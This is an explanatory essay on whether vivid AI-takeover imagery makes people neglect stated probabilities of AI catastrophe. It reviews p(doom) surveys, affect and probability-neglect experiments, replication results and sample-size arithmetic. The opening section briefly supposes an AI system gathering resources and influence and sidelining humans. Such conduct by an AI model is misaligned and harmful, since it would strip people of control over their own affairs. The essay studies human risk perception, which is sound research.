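# Does vivid takeover imagery make people ignore the stated probability of an AI catastrophe?

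## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain the power to override human decisions, whether through money and infrastructure or by force. Films usually show this as a long war against machines with human motives. Researchers who take the possibility seriously tend instead to imagine a system that pursues its own goal, gathers resources and influence to reach it, and destroys or sidelines people as a by-product. A takeover is one form of existential risk, which is any threat that could end the human species or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential.

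A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Individual estimates run from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% or more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely it is that progress in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That study's own participants, a self-selected Harvard audience, gave a median answer of about 50%. In the next round of the researcher survey, sent out in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The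 means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. About a quarter of those in the later round put the chance at 25% or more.

Such figures now reach people who have never heard of p(doom). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. This is a stated probability, meaning a chance of catastrophe that a survey, an article or an expert gives to readers, as opposed to their own estimate. Some critics think readers can't use such a number because images of killer robots and superintelligent machines have frightened them so badly that they would react the same way to a chance of one in a thousand as to one in ten. Others think people ignore the number because extinction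 is too abstract to frighten them.

Researchers usually test such claims with a survey experiment, in which they show randomly chosen groups of respondents different texts, numbers or pictures and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and prior worry, apart from sampling error, so any larger difference in their answers must come from what they saw. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of the researcher survey describes a simple case, in which the organisers randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of the extinction question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, to check whether the phrasing affected the answers. In 2023, the median answer for each of three wordings was either 5% or 10%.

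### The claim as an argument

The critics' claim is about takeover imagery and affect. Takeover imagery means pictures, film references or stories that show robots or a superintelligent system seizing control from humans. Affect is psychologists' term for the quick good or bad feeling that an outcome evokes.

1. Takeover imagery arouses strong affect.
2. Strong affect weakens people's response to probability, that is, the amount by which their concern or their support for a policy changes when the stated probability changes.
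3. So people who have seen takeover imagery judge the risk from AI without regard to the stated probability.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the condition in the third line probability neglect, which by definition occurs when a bad outcome arouses such strong emotion that a person attends to it and not to its likelihood. Probability neglect is one explanation of insensitivity to probability, which is a nearly flat response to different probabilities, whatever the reason. People may also give much the same answer to 0.1% and 10% because they distrust whoever supplied the number, or because a small percentage is hard to judge as large or small without a comparison, which psychologists discuss as a problem of evaluability.

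The argument can fail at several points. The first premise requires the picture to add feeling beyond what the words "human extinction" arouse by themselves, and a still from an old science fiction film may strike some viewers as silly. The second premise rests on experiments by Sunstein and by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, none of them about AI. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which give a reason to expect a weaker response to the probability but no reason to expect that response to disappear. If a higher stated probability raises someone's concern by 10 points instead of 30, that person has not disregarded the number.

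### Skynet as a charismatic threat

Agar and Vilaça (2025) develop this worry in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They take the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others treat as having superhuman powers, and extend it to events. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, which becomes self-aware and launches nuclear weapons at Russia in the 1991 film. They note a similar effect in conservation, where the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They argue that Skynet's charisma interferes with people's rational evaluation of future risks, so that AI draws worry away from climate change, which deserves it.

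Much of the essay is about the difference between what is possible and what is likely. Agar and Vilaça grant that a hostile superintelligence would break no law of logic or physics and would be very bad for us. The same is true of an alien battle fleet arriving in 2030, which nobody should worry much about. They therefore distinguish intrinsic causes of a change in worry, which provide new evidence about the threat, from extrinsic causes, which don't. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus wipes out most of humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi, while a paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic one. They count ChatGPT's achievements as an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, and conjecture that some of the recent increase in worry has extrinsic causes.

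Their insurance example comes closest to describing probability neglect. A widely watched film about kidnapped tourists leads a traveller to pay a high price for cover against abduction by terrorists in a place with no history of terrorism. They write that an insurer who noticed this would immediately try to sell the same customer cover against abduction by extraterrestrials. The joke works only if the customer would buy the second policy about as readily as the first, though the chance of a claim is far smaller.

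For the most part, though, Agar and Vilaça argue that people worry too much, not that they ignore a stated probability. They report no data on how anyone responds to a stated probability. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate it is hard to know how much worry would be too much. Worry based on a film may still be about right. They accept this in the case of climate change, where *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) drew attention to a real problem even though it showed an abrupt ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously.

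Their distinction is still useful for designing a test, because a stated probability from a credible source is an intrinsic reason for concern and a picture of Skynet is an extrinsic one. The claim that the picture adds worry is fairly modest. Probability neglect is the stronger claim that the picture stops people from reacting to the stated probability.

### The opposite claim

Writers who blame abstraction argue that people feel too little about extinction. Nobody has lived through one, and the word brings to mind no particular victim or place. An extinction framing (a message that presents AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction) may therefore provoke little feeling unless it includes vivid detail. People who feel nothing about an outcome have little reason to care whether its chance is 0.1% or 10%.

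Fear and abstraction would both make people insensitive to probability, so a survey that found only this insensitivity would not decide between them. The level of concern could, because it should be high at every stated probability if fear is the cause and low if abstraction is. Adding a picture of a robot should make the insensitivity worse if it comes from fear. If it comes from abstraction, the picture should reduce it by giving readers something concrete to connect the number to.

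### Level and slope

"Overreacting" to AI can refer to several different effects, each of which needs different evidence. A higher level of concern means people worry more at every stated probability. A flatter response means their concern changes less as the stated probability changes. With distorted weighting, people still worry more about higher probabilities, but out of proportion, as when someone treats a 0.1% chance as though it were 2%. Full neglect means their concern does not change with the stated probability at all.

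Suppose respondents rate their concern about an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100 after reading one of three stated probabilities. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Invented average ratings | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Rise per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 20 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Pictures that only raise the level | 35 | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Pictures that flatten the response | 60 | 62 | 64 | 2 |

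The probabilities, unlike the ratings, are close to ones that experts have given. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert answered 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% by 2100 if it progresses rapidly.

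Each row of the table follows a straight line when the probability is on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as one step:

concern = a + b × log₁₀(p)

Here p is the stated probability in percent, so its logarithm is −1, 0 or 1. The constant a is the level of concern at a stated probability of 1%, and b is the slope. Without pictures, a is 35 and b is 15. Pictures that only raise the level of concern increase a to 50 and leave b unchanged. People who see them are more worried, perhaps more than they should be, but respond just as much to the stated probability. In the bottom row, a is 62 and b is 2. These people are more worried still on average, and their concern is almost the same whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten. Full neglect would be a slope of zero, for instance a rating of 62 in all three columns.

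Distorted weighting is harder to detect from such ratings, because respondents do not know what a point on the scale is worth and few are likely to treat it as a measure of expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm). Between the first column and the last, the stated probability grows a hundredfold, while concern in the group without pictures grows only two and a half times. If concern had to be proportional to expected loss, a person who gave a rating of 50 for a 10% chance should give 5 for 1% and 0.5 for 0.1%, so even this group would be giving small chances far too much weight. But people whose concern rises more slowly than expected loss may still have noticed the stated probability and used it.

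### Why a test must vary both the number and the imagery

An experiment that varies only the imagery can establish that pictures frighten people, but not that they make people neglect probability. Suppose a researcher tells every respondent that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and shows pictures to half of them. If the pictures raise concern by the same amount at every probability, concern rises from 50 to 65. If they make concern less sensitive to the stated probability, it rises from 50 to 64, and an ordinary survey could not detect the one-point difference. At a stated probability of 0.1%, the same two kinds of picture would give 35 and 60, but a researcher who tested only that probability would still see just an increase and could not tell whether sensitivity had changed.

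Varying only the stated probability also can't show that the pictures make people ignore it. If everyone sees the pictures and the ratings come out at 60, 62 and 64, the researcher has found insensitivity to probability, but the ratings might have been just as flat without the pictures.

The smallest adequate experiment therefore has four groups. Some respondents read 0.1% and others 10%, and within each of these halves some see takeover imagery and others do not, all by random assignment. The researcher then works out how much concern rises between 0.1% and 10% among people who saw the imagery, and subtracts the rise among people who did not:

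- Pictures that only raise the level give (65 − 35) − (50 − 20) = 0.
- Pictures that flatten the response give (64 − 60) − (50 − 20) = −26.

Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. It is negative if takeover imagery causes neglect, and positive if abstraction causes neglect and imagery counteracts it, so one design can help test both claims. For example, with invented ratings of 10 and 14 for plain text, and 20 and 50 for text with pictures, the interaction is (50 − 20) − (14 − 10) = +26.

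The interaction supports the claim only if certain conditions hold. The text should describe the same catastrophe in all four groups, because a picture of marching robots might otherwise change what respondents think the 10% refers to. Respondents who see no imagery must react to the number at least somewhat, or there is no reaction for the imagery to weaken. The study should also ask respondents how frightened they felt, to check the first premise, and how likely they themselves now think the catastrophe is. Without that second answer, researchers couldn't distinguish people who ignored the number from people who read it and didn't believe it.

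### The ceiling problem

The upper limit of a rating scale can by itself produce a negative interaction between pictures and stated probability. Suppose worry ratings without pictures are 20, 35 and 50 at three increasing probabilities, and pictures add 60 points of worry at each one. The ratings with pictures should be 80, 95 and 110, but on a scale that stops at 100 the researcher records 80, 95 and 100. The recorded rise from the lowest probability to the highest is then 20 points instead of 30, which gives an interaction of −10 even though the pictures did not make people less sensitive to probability.

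A ceiling effect may not be visible in the averages. Suppose that half of the people who see pictures choose 100 at every stated probability because the scale goes no higher, while the other half answer 20, 35 and 50 like everybody else. The averages are then 60, 67.5 and 75. None is near the top of the scale, yet the slope has dropped from 15 to 7.5. Some of the people who chose 100 may well have been more alarmed by 10% than by 0.1% but unable to show it. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many respondents chose the highest answer, using lower stated probabilities, or asking a question with no maximum answer, such as how much money a government should spend on prevention. The abstraction claim has the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where people who start near zero cannot show a fall.

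Policy questions often allow only yes or no, and whether pictures appear to weaken the effect of the stated probability can then also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a higher stated probability raises support for a law from 50% to 65% among people who saw no pictures, and from 80% to 88% among people who did. The increase is 15 percentage points in the first group and only 8 in the second, but the odds of support (supporters divided by opponents) grow by a factor of a little over 1.8 in both. A researcher should therefore choose the unit before seeing the results.

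### How many people a test needs

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out the reason in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and went through the algebra again in a 2023 post of the same title. Take N respondents whose answers have a standard deviation of σ, and divide them equally among the four groups. The main effect of the stated probability is the average rating of everyone who read 10% minus the average rating of everyone who read 0.1%. Each average comes from N/2 people, so the standard error of the difference, which measures its margin of chance variation, is

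√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is four times harder to make out against the noise. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many people. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The few experiments that do detect it will, on average, overstate it more than threefold.

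The number 16 depends on the assumption of half the size, which Gelman offers as a reasonable default. An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the sample. One that is twice as large needs no extra people at all, and this happens when an effect is present in one half of the sample and wholly absent in the other. For takeover imagery the rule takes a convenient form. Let r be the share of the response to probability that survives the pictures. The sample must then be

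((1 + r) / (1 − r))²

times as large as the one that would detect the main effect of the stated probability in the same experiment. Under full neglect r is 0 and the multiple is 1. In the invented table a rise of 30 points shrinks to 4, which makes r about 0.13 and the multiple 1.7. But if the rise shrinks only from 30 points to 18, r is 0.6 and the multiple is 16. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore detect full neglect and easily miss a partial flattening. When such an experiment finds no interaction, it counts against the claim that frightened people ignore the number altogether, and says little about whether they discount it somewhat.

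Researchers who have run a simple experiment may underestimate how many people they need when they add a second factor. A post on the research methods blog Data Colada gives the example of a study with 100 people split into two groups. If the second factor reduces the original effect by 70%, the new study needs four times as many people in each group. It also has four groups instead of two, so the total is 800.

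Small effects require much larger samples. Suppose, again with invented figures, that concern ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that raising the stated probability from 0.1% to 10% increases concern by 5 points without pictures and by 3 points with them. Detecting the average effect of 4 points with 80% power takes about 1,800 respondents, while detecting the 2-point difference between the effects with and without pictures takes about 28,000.

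A test for neglect should directly compare how strongly people respond to probability with and without pictures. Testing each half of the sample separately, and declaring neglect if the response is statistically significant only without pictures, can mislead. Data Colada lists this practice among the reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies have seemed to work. If the effects are 5 points without pictures and 3 with them, each with a standard error of 2, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which chance could easily produce even if the pictures had no effect on the response to probability.

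## Evidence that strong emotion weakens the response to probability

The idea that strong affect weakens people's response to probability comes from experiments on electric shocks, film stars and cancer. The best known appeared in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Participants imagined a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of a $20 penalty instead. The chance was 1% for some people, 99% for others and 100% for the rest. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median payments at 1% and 99%:

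| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

If payments were proportional to the probability, they would be 99 times as high in the second column as in the first. Even the payments to avoid losing cash rose by much less than that. A 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, and people offered five times as much to avoid it. But people facing the cash loss clearly took the probability into account, whereas people facing the shock offered almost as much to avoid a remote chance as a near certainty.

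The two rows also cross, with people paying more to avoid the shock than the penalty at 1% and less at 99%. If the shock had merely worried people more, they would have paid more to avoid it at both probabilities. Neither an upper limit on the answers nor the choice of units can explain the crossing, because these can narrow a gap between two groups but not reverse it. From 1% to 99%, payments rose by $3 for the shock and $17 for the penalty, so the interaction in dollars is (10 − 7) − (18 − 1) = −14. Taken at face value, this means people responded less to probability when the outcome was a shock.

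### Feeling and calculation

Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the pattern through prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. Applied to these payments, it gives

payment = v × w(p),

where v is the value of avoiding the outcome for certain and w(p) is the weight that people give to a probability p. The curve w is S-shaped, steep near 0% and 100% and flatter in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that emotional outcomes bend it further. People then respond strongly to the step from impossible to barely possible, and to the step from almost certain to certain, but little to anything in the middle. Dividing one payment by another removes v and leaves only the weights. For the penalty, a 1% chance had about 6% of the weight of a 99% chance. For the shock it had 70%.

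In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich distinguish two ways of deciding what something is worth. People who calculate work out how much of it there is, and each extra unit adds about as much value as the last, while people who go by feeling consult their reaction to the thing itself, which changes much less with the amount. In a risky choice, the probability takes the place of the amount. The thought of a shock is about as unpleasant at a 1% chance as at a 99% chance, but anyone can work out 1% of $20.

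Sunstein built his account of probability neglect on this work, but his claim is milder than critics' claim about AI. He writes that large variations in probability "can, and often do, make a difference", but far less of one than standard theory predicts when emotions are strong. He also separates neglect from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely because examples come easily to mind. Someone who thinks a takeover is more likely after watching a film about killer robots has changed their estimate of the probability rather than ignored it. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

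### The kiss that did not replicate

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments tested the theory on a pleasant outcome by asking people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. Of the 20 people who were certain to get the prize they chose, 7 (35%) chose the kiss. Of the 20 who had only a 1% chance of getting it, 14 (70%) did. The theory predicts this reversal because a 1% chance of a kiss is still exciting, while a 1% chance of $50 is worth about 50 cents. However, the groups were small, and the result would not have been statistically significant if one person had chosen differently.

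Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 published findings on samples from 36 countries and territories, using procedures that other researchers had reviewed in advance. The kiss was chosen by 47% of people when the chance of getting it was 1% and by 51% when it was certain. The effect size (Cohen's d, a difference expressed in standard deviations) was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to −0.03, compared with +0.74 in the original experiment.

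The whole interval lies on the opposite side of zero from the prediction, so with these materials the replication rules out even a small effect in the predicted direction. The reversed effect is too small to support a theory. About half the participants chose the kiss in each condition, which left plenty of room for a shift either way. There is also little sign that the average hides a strong effect in some places, since 95% of the individual samples showed no significant difference and fewer than 2% showed one in the predicted direction.

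A defender of the theory could reply that a film star's kiss excites people less than it did in 2001, and so was not an emotional outcome for the new participants. That may be true, but the theory would still lose one of its original demonstrations.

Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, which is more relevant to AI because it concerns fear. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an online index of replications, lists Many Labs 2 as the only replication of the paper. Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser later asked how much people would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless shock, and found that the amount did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance. This agrees with the original result for shocks, but does not by itself show that emotion was the cause. The failure of the kiss experiment to replicate should also lower confidence in the comparison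 between shock and penalty, because both test the prediction that people's response weakens less at a 1% chance when the outcome is emotional, and the larger test went against it.

### Outcomes without a price

A shock differs from a $20 penalty in more than the emotion it arouses. The penalty has a stated dollar value, so a person who hears that the chance is 99% can multiply and offer a little under $20 to avoid it. Avoiding an electric shock has no familiar price, so people may settle on a modest sum like $7 or $10, with no obvious way to adjust it for the probability. If that is what happened, payments to avoid a dull outcome without a price, such as an hour in a waiting room, would vary just as little with the probability.

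People may offer only slightly more money for a much larger reduction in risk even when researchers have not tried to arouse emotion. Sunstein describes a study of serious injuries in which people offered only 20% more to reduce the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction was three times as large. He accepts that people are insensitive to differences between low probabilities whether or not emotions are involved.

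Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tried to deal with the problem by using each participant's own prices. For each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss, forty students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without it. They then made 13 choices between drugs with different chances of causing these side effects, and 13 matching choices in which their own prices replaced the side effects.

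Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, and must choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for the fever drug and 2.50 for the insomnia drug, so a student who calculates chooses the insomnia drug. A student who ignores the probabilities and compares only the outcomes chooses the fever drug. The same student later chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

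The students chose the option with the smaller expected loss 61% of the time when the choice was about money and 49% when it was about side effects. On average, they reversed their preference in 46% of the matched pairs. They rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the sum they had named for it. In a third study, which recorded what information people looked at, participants paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were emotional.

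These results are better evidence than two sets of median prices, but they don't rule out the pricing explanation. If the student's 20 francs was a rough guess, their choices between drugs could look mistaken even if they had weighed the probabilities carefully. Pachur and colleagues partly answer this by repeating their analysis of decision strategies with ratings of how upsetting each side effect was, and getting much the same result. A more basic difference between money and side effects is that people can multiply 20 francs by 15% but can't do the same with a fever, so they have little reason to study the fever's probability.

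Fuławka and Pachur nevertheless read the evidence as showing that negative emotion strongly shapes the weighting curve for non-monetary outcomes. A clean test would compare upsetting and dull outcomes that have no price. The nearest case that Sunstein cites is a set of studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues on two sources of radiation, nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, and radon, which does not. People who read about nuclear waste responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Sunstein gives no matching comparison for radon, so it is unclear whether outrage caused the insensitivity. But at the same risk, people felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, and the difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk.

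### The same cancer described in two ways

Sunstein also ran an experiment that avoids the comparison with money. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Within each group, some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Everyone chose from the same list: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and $800 or more. A test of takeover imagery would need the same four-group design, with pictures in place of vivid words.

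| Average payment (median) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio of averages | Rise in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 2.73 | $123.19 |
| Emotional description | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 1.81 | $108.35 |

Sunstein compares the percentage increases. The higher risk raised the average payment by 173% under the plain description and by 81% under the emotional one, so emotion seems to have more than halved the effect of probability. But the increase in dollars was $108 with the emotional wording, 88% of the $123 increase without it. The emotional wording added about $62 to the average payment at the lower risk and $47 at the higher one. Adding similar amounts to a small payment and a large one shrinks the percentage difference between them, so most of the apparent weakening comes from the emotional wording raising payments at both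 risk levels.

The experiment was far too small to establish either reading. The averages imply that the four groups had 20, 18, 22 and 23 members, and Sunstein's test statistics imply that individual payments had a standard deviation of nearly $200. The interaction is −$15, with a standard error of about $86 and a 95% interval from roughly −$185 to +$155. That interval includes complete neglect of probability under the emotional description, which would be −$123, and a large effect in the opposite direction, with emotion making people much more responsive to probability. If the true increases were $123 and $108, an experiment would need about 20,000 students to detect the difference as reliably as this one could detect the main effect of probability.

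Even the increase in the average payment under the emotional wording, from $129.61 to $188.33, could be due to chance, since a difference that large would arise by luck about one time in five (p = 0.19). The only statistically clear result is that students paid more to eliminate the higher risk, an average of $220.73 against $103.57 for the lower one. Sunstein acknowledges that the interaction is not significant, but still concludes that probability had little effect on payments when the wording was emotional. That is hard to square with the average payment under that wording, which was 81% higher for the higher risk. The medians fit his conclusion better, since they stayed at $100 under the emotional wording. But the list had no option between $100 and $200, so many students could have offered more without moving the median, and Sunstein advises caution about it.

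Sunstein returned to the arsenic question in a later paper with Zeckhauser. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) reported that students offered four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after an emotional account of cancer. Because that comparison uses a single probability, it doesn't test whether emotion weakened their response to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also found that payments under the vivid description did not change when the risk differed tenfold. This supports probability neglect if payments under a plain description did change.

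### From personal risks to AI

The cancer experiment is the closest model for a study of takeover imagery because it changes how people picture an outcome while keeping the outcome the same. It gives some reason to expect vivid material to raise concern, but very little information about whether such material makes people less sensitive to probability. The plain description already mentioned cancer, which most people dread, so the two versions may have differed too little to reveal this effect.

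Participants in all these experiments were also judging risks to themselves. Someone who offers $100 to avoid cancer has other uses for the money, and may sensibly treat two tiny personal risks as equally negligible. A question about AI policy concerns everybody, and people can answer it without spending any money. Sunstein points out that a risk of 1 in 500,000, which an individual might reasonably ignore, deserves a regulator's attention when 200 million people face it. That works out to 400 expected victims. People who think like regulators about AI policy might therefore respond more to probability than they do when buying safety for themselves. They might also respond less, since they lose nothing by answering carelessly.

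The pricing explanation applies even more strongly to extinction than to a shock, since hardly anyone could say what avoiding extinction is worth in dollars. People might therefore give similar answers at 0.1% and 10% without feeling any fear. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* describes other reasons for ignoring probability, including moral principle. A person who believes that no company may risk human survival could oppose a project at either probability, whether or not they have seen a *Terminator* film.

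Rottenstreich and Hsee's theory also makes no clear prediction for the probabilities that experts give for an AI catastrophe. The weighting curve is steep just above zero and flat in the middle, but the theory does not specify where the steep part ends. If it extends to 10%, strong emotion could even increase the difference between people's reactions to 0.1% and 10%. The shock experiment compared 1% with 99%, and the cancer risks were 0.001% or lower, a range where people find numbers hard to judge without a comparison.

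A stated probability may affect people's decisions more than their worry. In experiments that Sunstein cites, people waited through a countdown for a painful shock. Their physiological reactions depended on how strong they expected the shock to be, but not on how likely it was. In a study of risky investments, the probability of a loss changed the price people would pay but hardly changed how worried they felt. A survey on AI could likewise find that raising the stated probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% barely changes people's worry but considerably changes their support for regulation.

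## Whether concern about AI follows the probability people are given

No experiment seems to have given randomly chosen groups different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and then compared their worry or their support for regulation. Searches of the web and preprint servers turned up none. A study may still exist, because those searches did not cover political science journals directly, or the registries of the Open Science Framework and the American Economic Association, where researchers log experiments before running them.

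Researchers have tested aspects of AI messages other than the stated probability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the features of a proposed rule, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) varied the theme of a warning in a test on 1,063 people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and their views did not change significantly. None of these designs can show whether people worry more about a 10% chance of catastrophe than a 0.1% chance.

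The remaining evidence is indirect. One set of experiments gave people probabilities of extinction without mentioning AI. The other studies are about AI but rely on people's own probability estimates.

### Dividing money among stated risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine directing an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants divided $100 million among efforts to prevent three possible disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. For each disaster, they read its current probability and how far that probability would fall if the whole budget went to preventing it. Both numbers varied at random from problem to problem. The study did not describe the disasters vividly, and none involved AI.

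The best way to spend the money is not obvious. Let s be the chance that humanity survives a given disaster if nobody spends anything on it, a the increase in that chance if the whole budget goes to it, and v the share of the budget that it receives. The disasters are independent, so the chance of surviving all three is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃).

Suppose the disasters have probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and the whole budget would lower any one of them by 10 percentage points. Without any spending, humanity has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% chance of surviving. Spending everything on the likeliest disaster raises the chance of surviving it from 20% to 30%, which multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, to 12%. Spending everything on the least likely one raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, which multiplies the overall chance by only 1.125, to 9%. The same 10 points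 help more against the likeliest disaster because the chance of surviving it is lower to begin with.

An extra dollar spent on a disaster increases the overall chance of survival in proportion to 1/(s/a + v). The money should therefore go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio of s to a, which Elga and colleagues call its complacency. Spending raises s/a + v for that disaster, and if this sum reaches the next disaster's ratio, the rest of the money should be split between the two. In the example the ratios are 2, 5 and 8. Spending the whole budget on the first disaster raises its sum only from 2 to 3, still below 5, so the other two should get nothing.

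Elga and colleagues recruited about 3,600 people online, of whom 2,072 finished and passed an attention check. Each worked through six of 120 such problems. On average, they gave more money to more likely disasters, but the increase was much smaller than the best solution requires. They responded better to how effective the spending would be.

To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule in which a disaster's share of the money falls with the chance of surviving it and rises with the effectiveness of spending. In the first experiment, with 783 people, the weight on the chance of survival was 0.97. When they fitted the same rule to the best solutions it was 3.63, so participants gave this chance a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. For effectiveness the weights were 2.39 and 2.98, or about 80%. In the example above, the participants' rule would divide the money like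 this:

| Probability of disaster | Best division | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100 million | $40 million |
| 50% | $0 | $33 million |
| 20% | $0 | $27 million |

The participants' rule gives humanity a 10.6% chance of survival, compared with 12% for the best division and 10.4% for three equal shares. People who follow the rule have noticed the probabilities, but their division improves on equal shares by only 0.2 percentage points.

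Fear is an unlikely explanation, since nothing in the task was frightening. A better one is that people are used to problems in which benefits add up. If the goal were to prevent as many disasters as possible on average, a 10-point reduction in a disaster's probability would be worth the same whatever its current probability. Participants did not fully follow that logic, or they would have put all the money where it was most effective. But Elga and colleagues think participants relied on habits that suit adding better than multiplying.

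Participants did no better when the same problems were worded differently. In a second experiment, one group read the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen, and another group also read by how much the budget would multiply that chance. Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference, and the average divisions were strongly correlated across the versions (0.83 or more). However, one of the tests they cite could not have found a difference, because it compares average shares, and three shares of one budget always average a third. The fitted weight on the chance of survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and 0.40 with the new wordings. The multiplier also seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

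These experiments come closest to testing how people respond to stated probabilities of extinction, and they found a weak response. It was probably easier than usual for people to respond, because they saw three probabilities side by side, while someone who reads a single figure in a newspaper has nothing to compare it with. On the other hand, participants were judged against the best answer to a budgeting problem, which is a much harder standard than being more worried by 10% than by 0.1%. Every disaster also had a probability above 1%, so nobody had to judge a chance as small as one in a thousand.

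### Why hearing "5%" can lower an estimate

People given a higher probability should be more concerned than people given a lower one, but not necessarily more concerned than they were before, because their own estimate may already have been higher. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of the American public by AI Impacts, with about 570 respondents in all and 500 in the main one. Respondents gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short texts presented as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, and gave their p(doom) again. Before reading, their median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%.

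The arguments barely changed people's estimates. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because people who worry about extinction cite it constantly. A reader who commented on the results suggested that respondents may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. The argument mentioned that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and most respondents had just given a higher number.

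A simple formula describes this kind of adjustment:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (stated probability − old estimate)

Here w runs from 0, for a person who ignores the source, to 1, for a person who adopts its number outright. With an invented w of 0.25, the results for two respondents are:

| Old estimate | After reading 0.1% | After reading 5% | After reading 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
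| 1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The person who began at 11% becomes less pessimistic after reading any of the three numbers, while the person who began at 1% becomes more pessimistic after reading 5% or 10%. Yet both end up about 2.5 points higher after reading 10% than after 0.1%, so they respond equally to the stated probability. If concern follows the estimate, a campaigner who quotes 5% to alarm people may reassure many of them, and the 10% in the *Los Angeles Times* headline would hardly have changed the typical respondent's concern.

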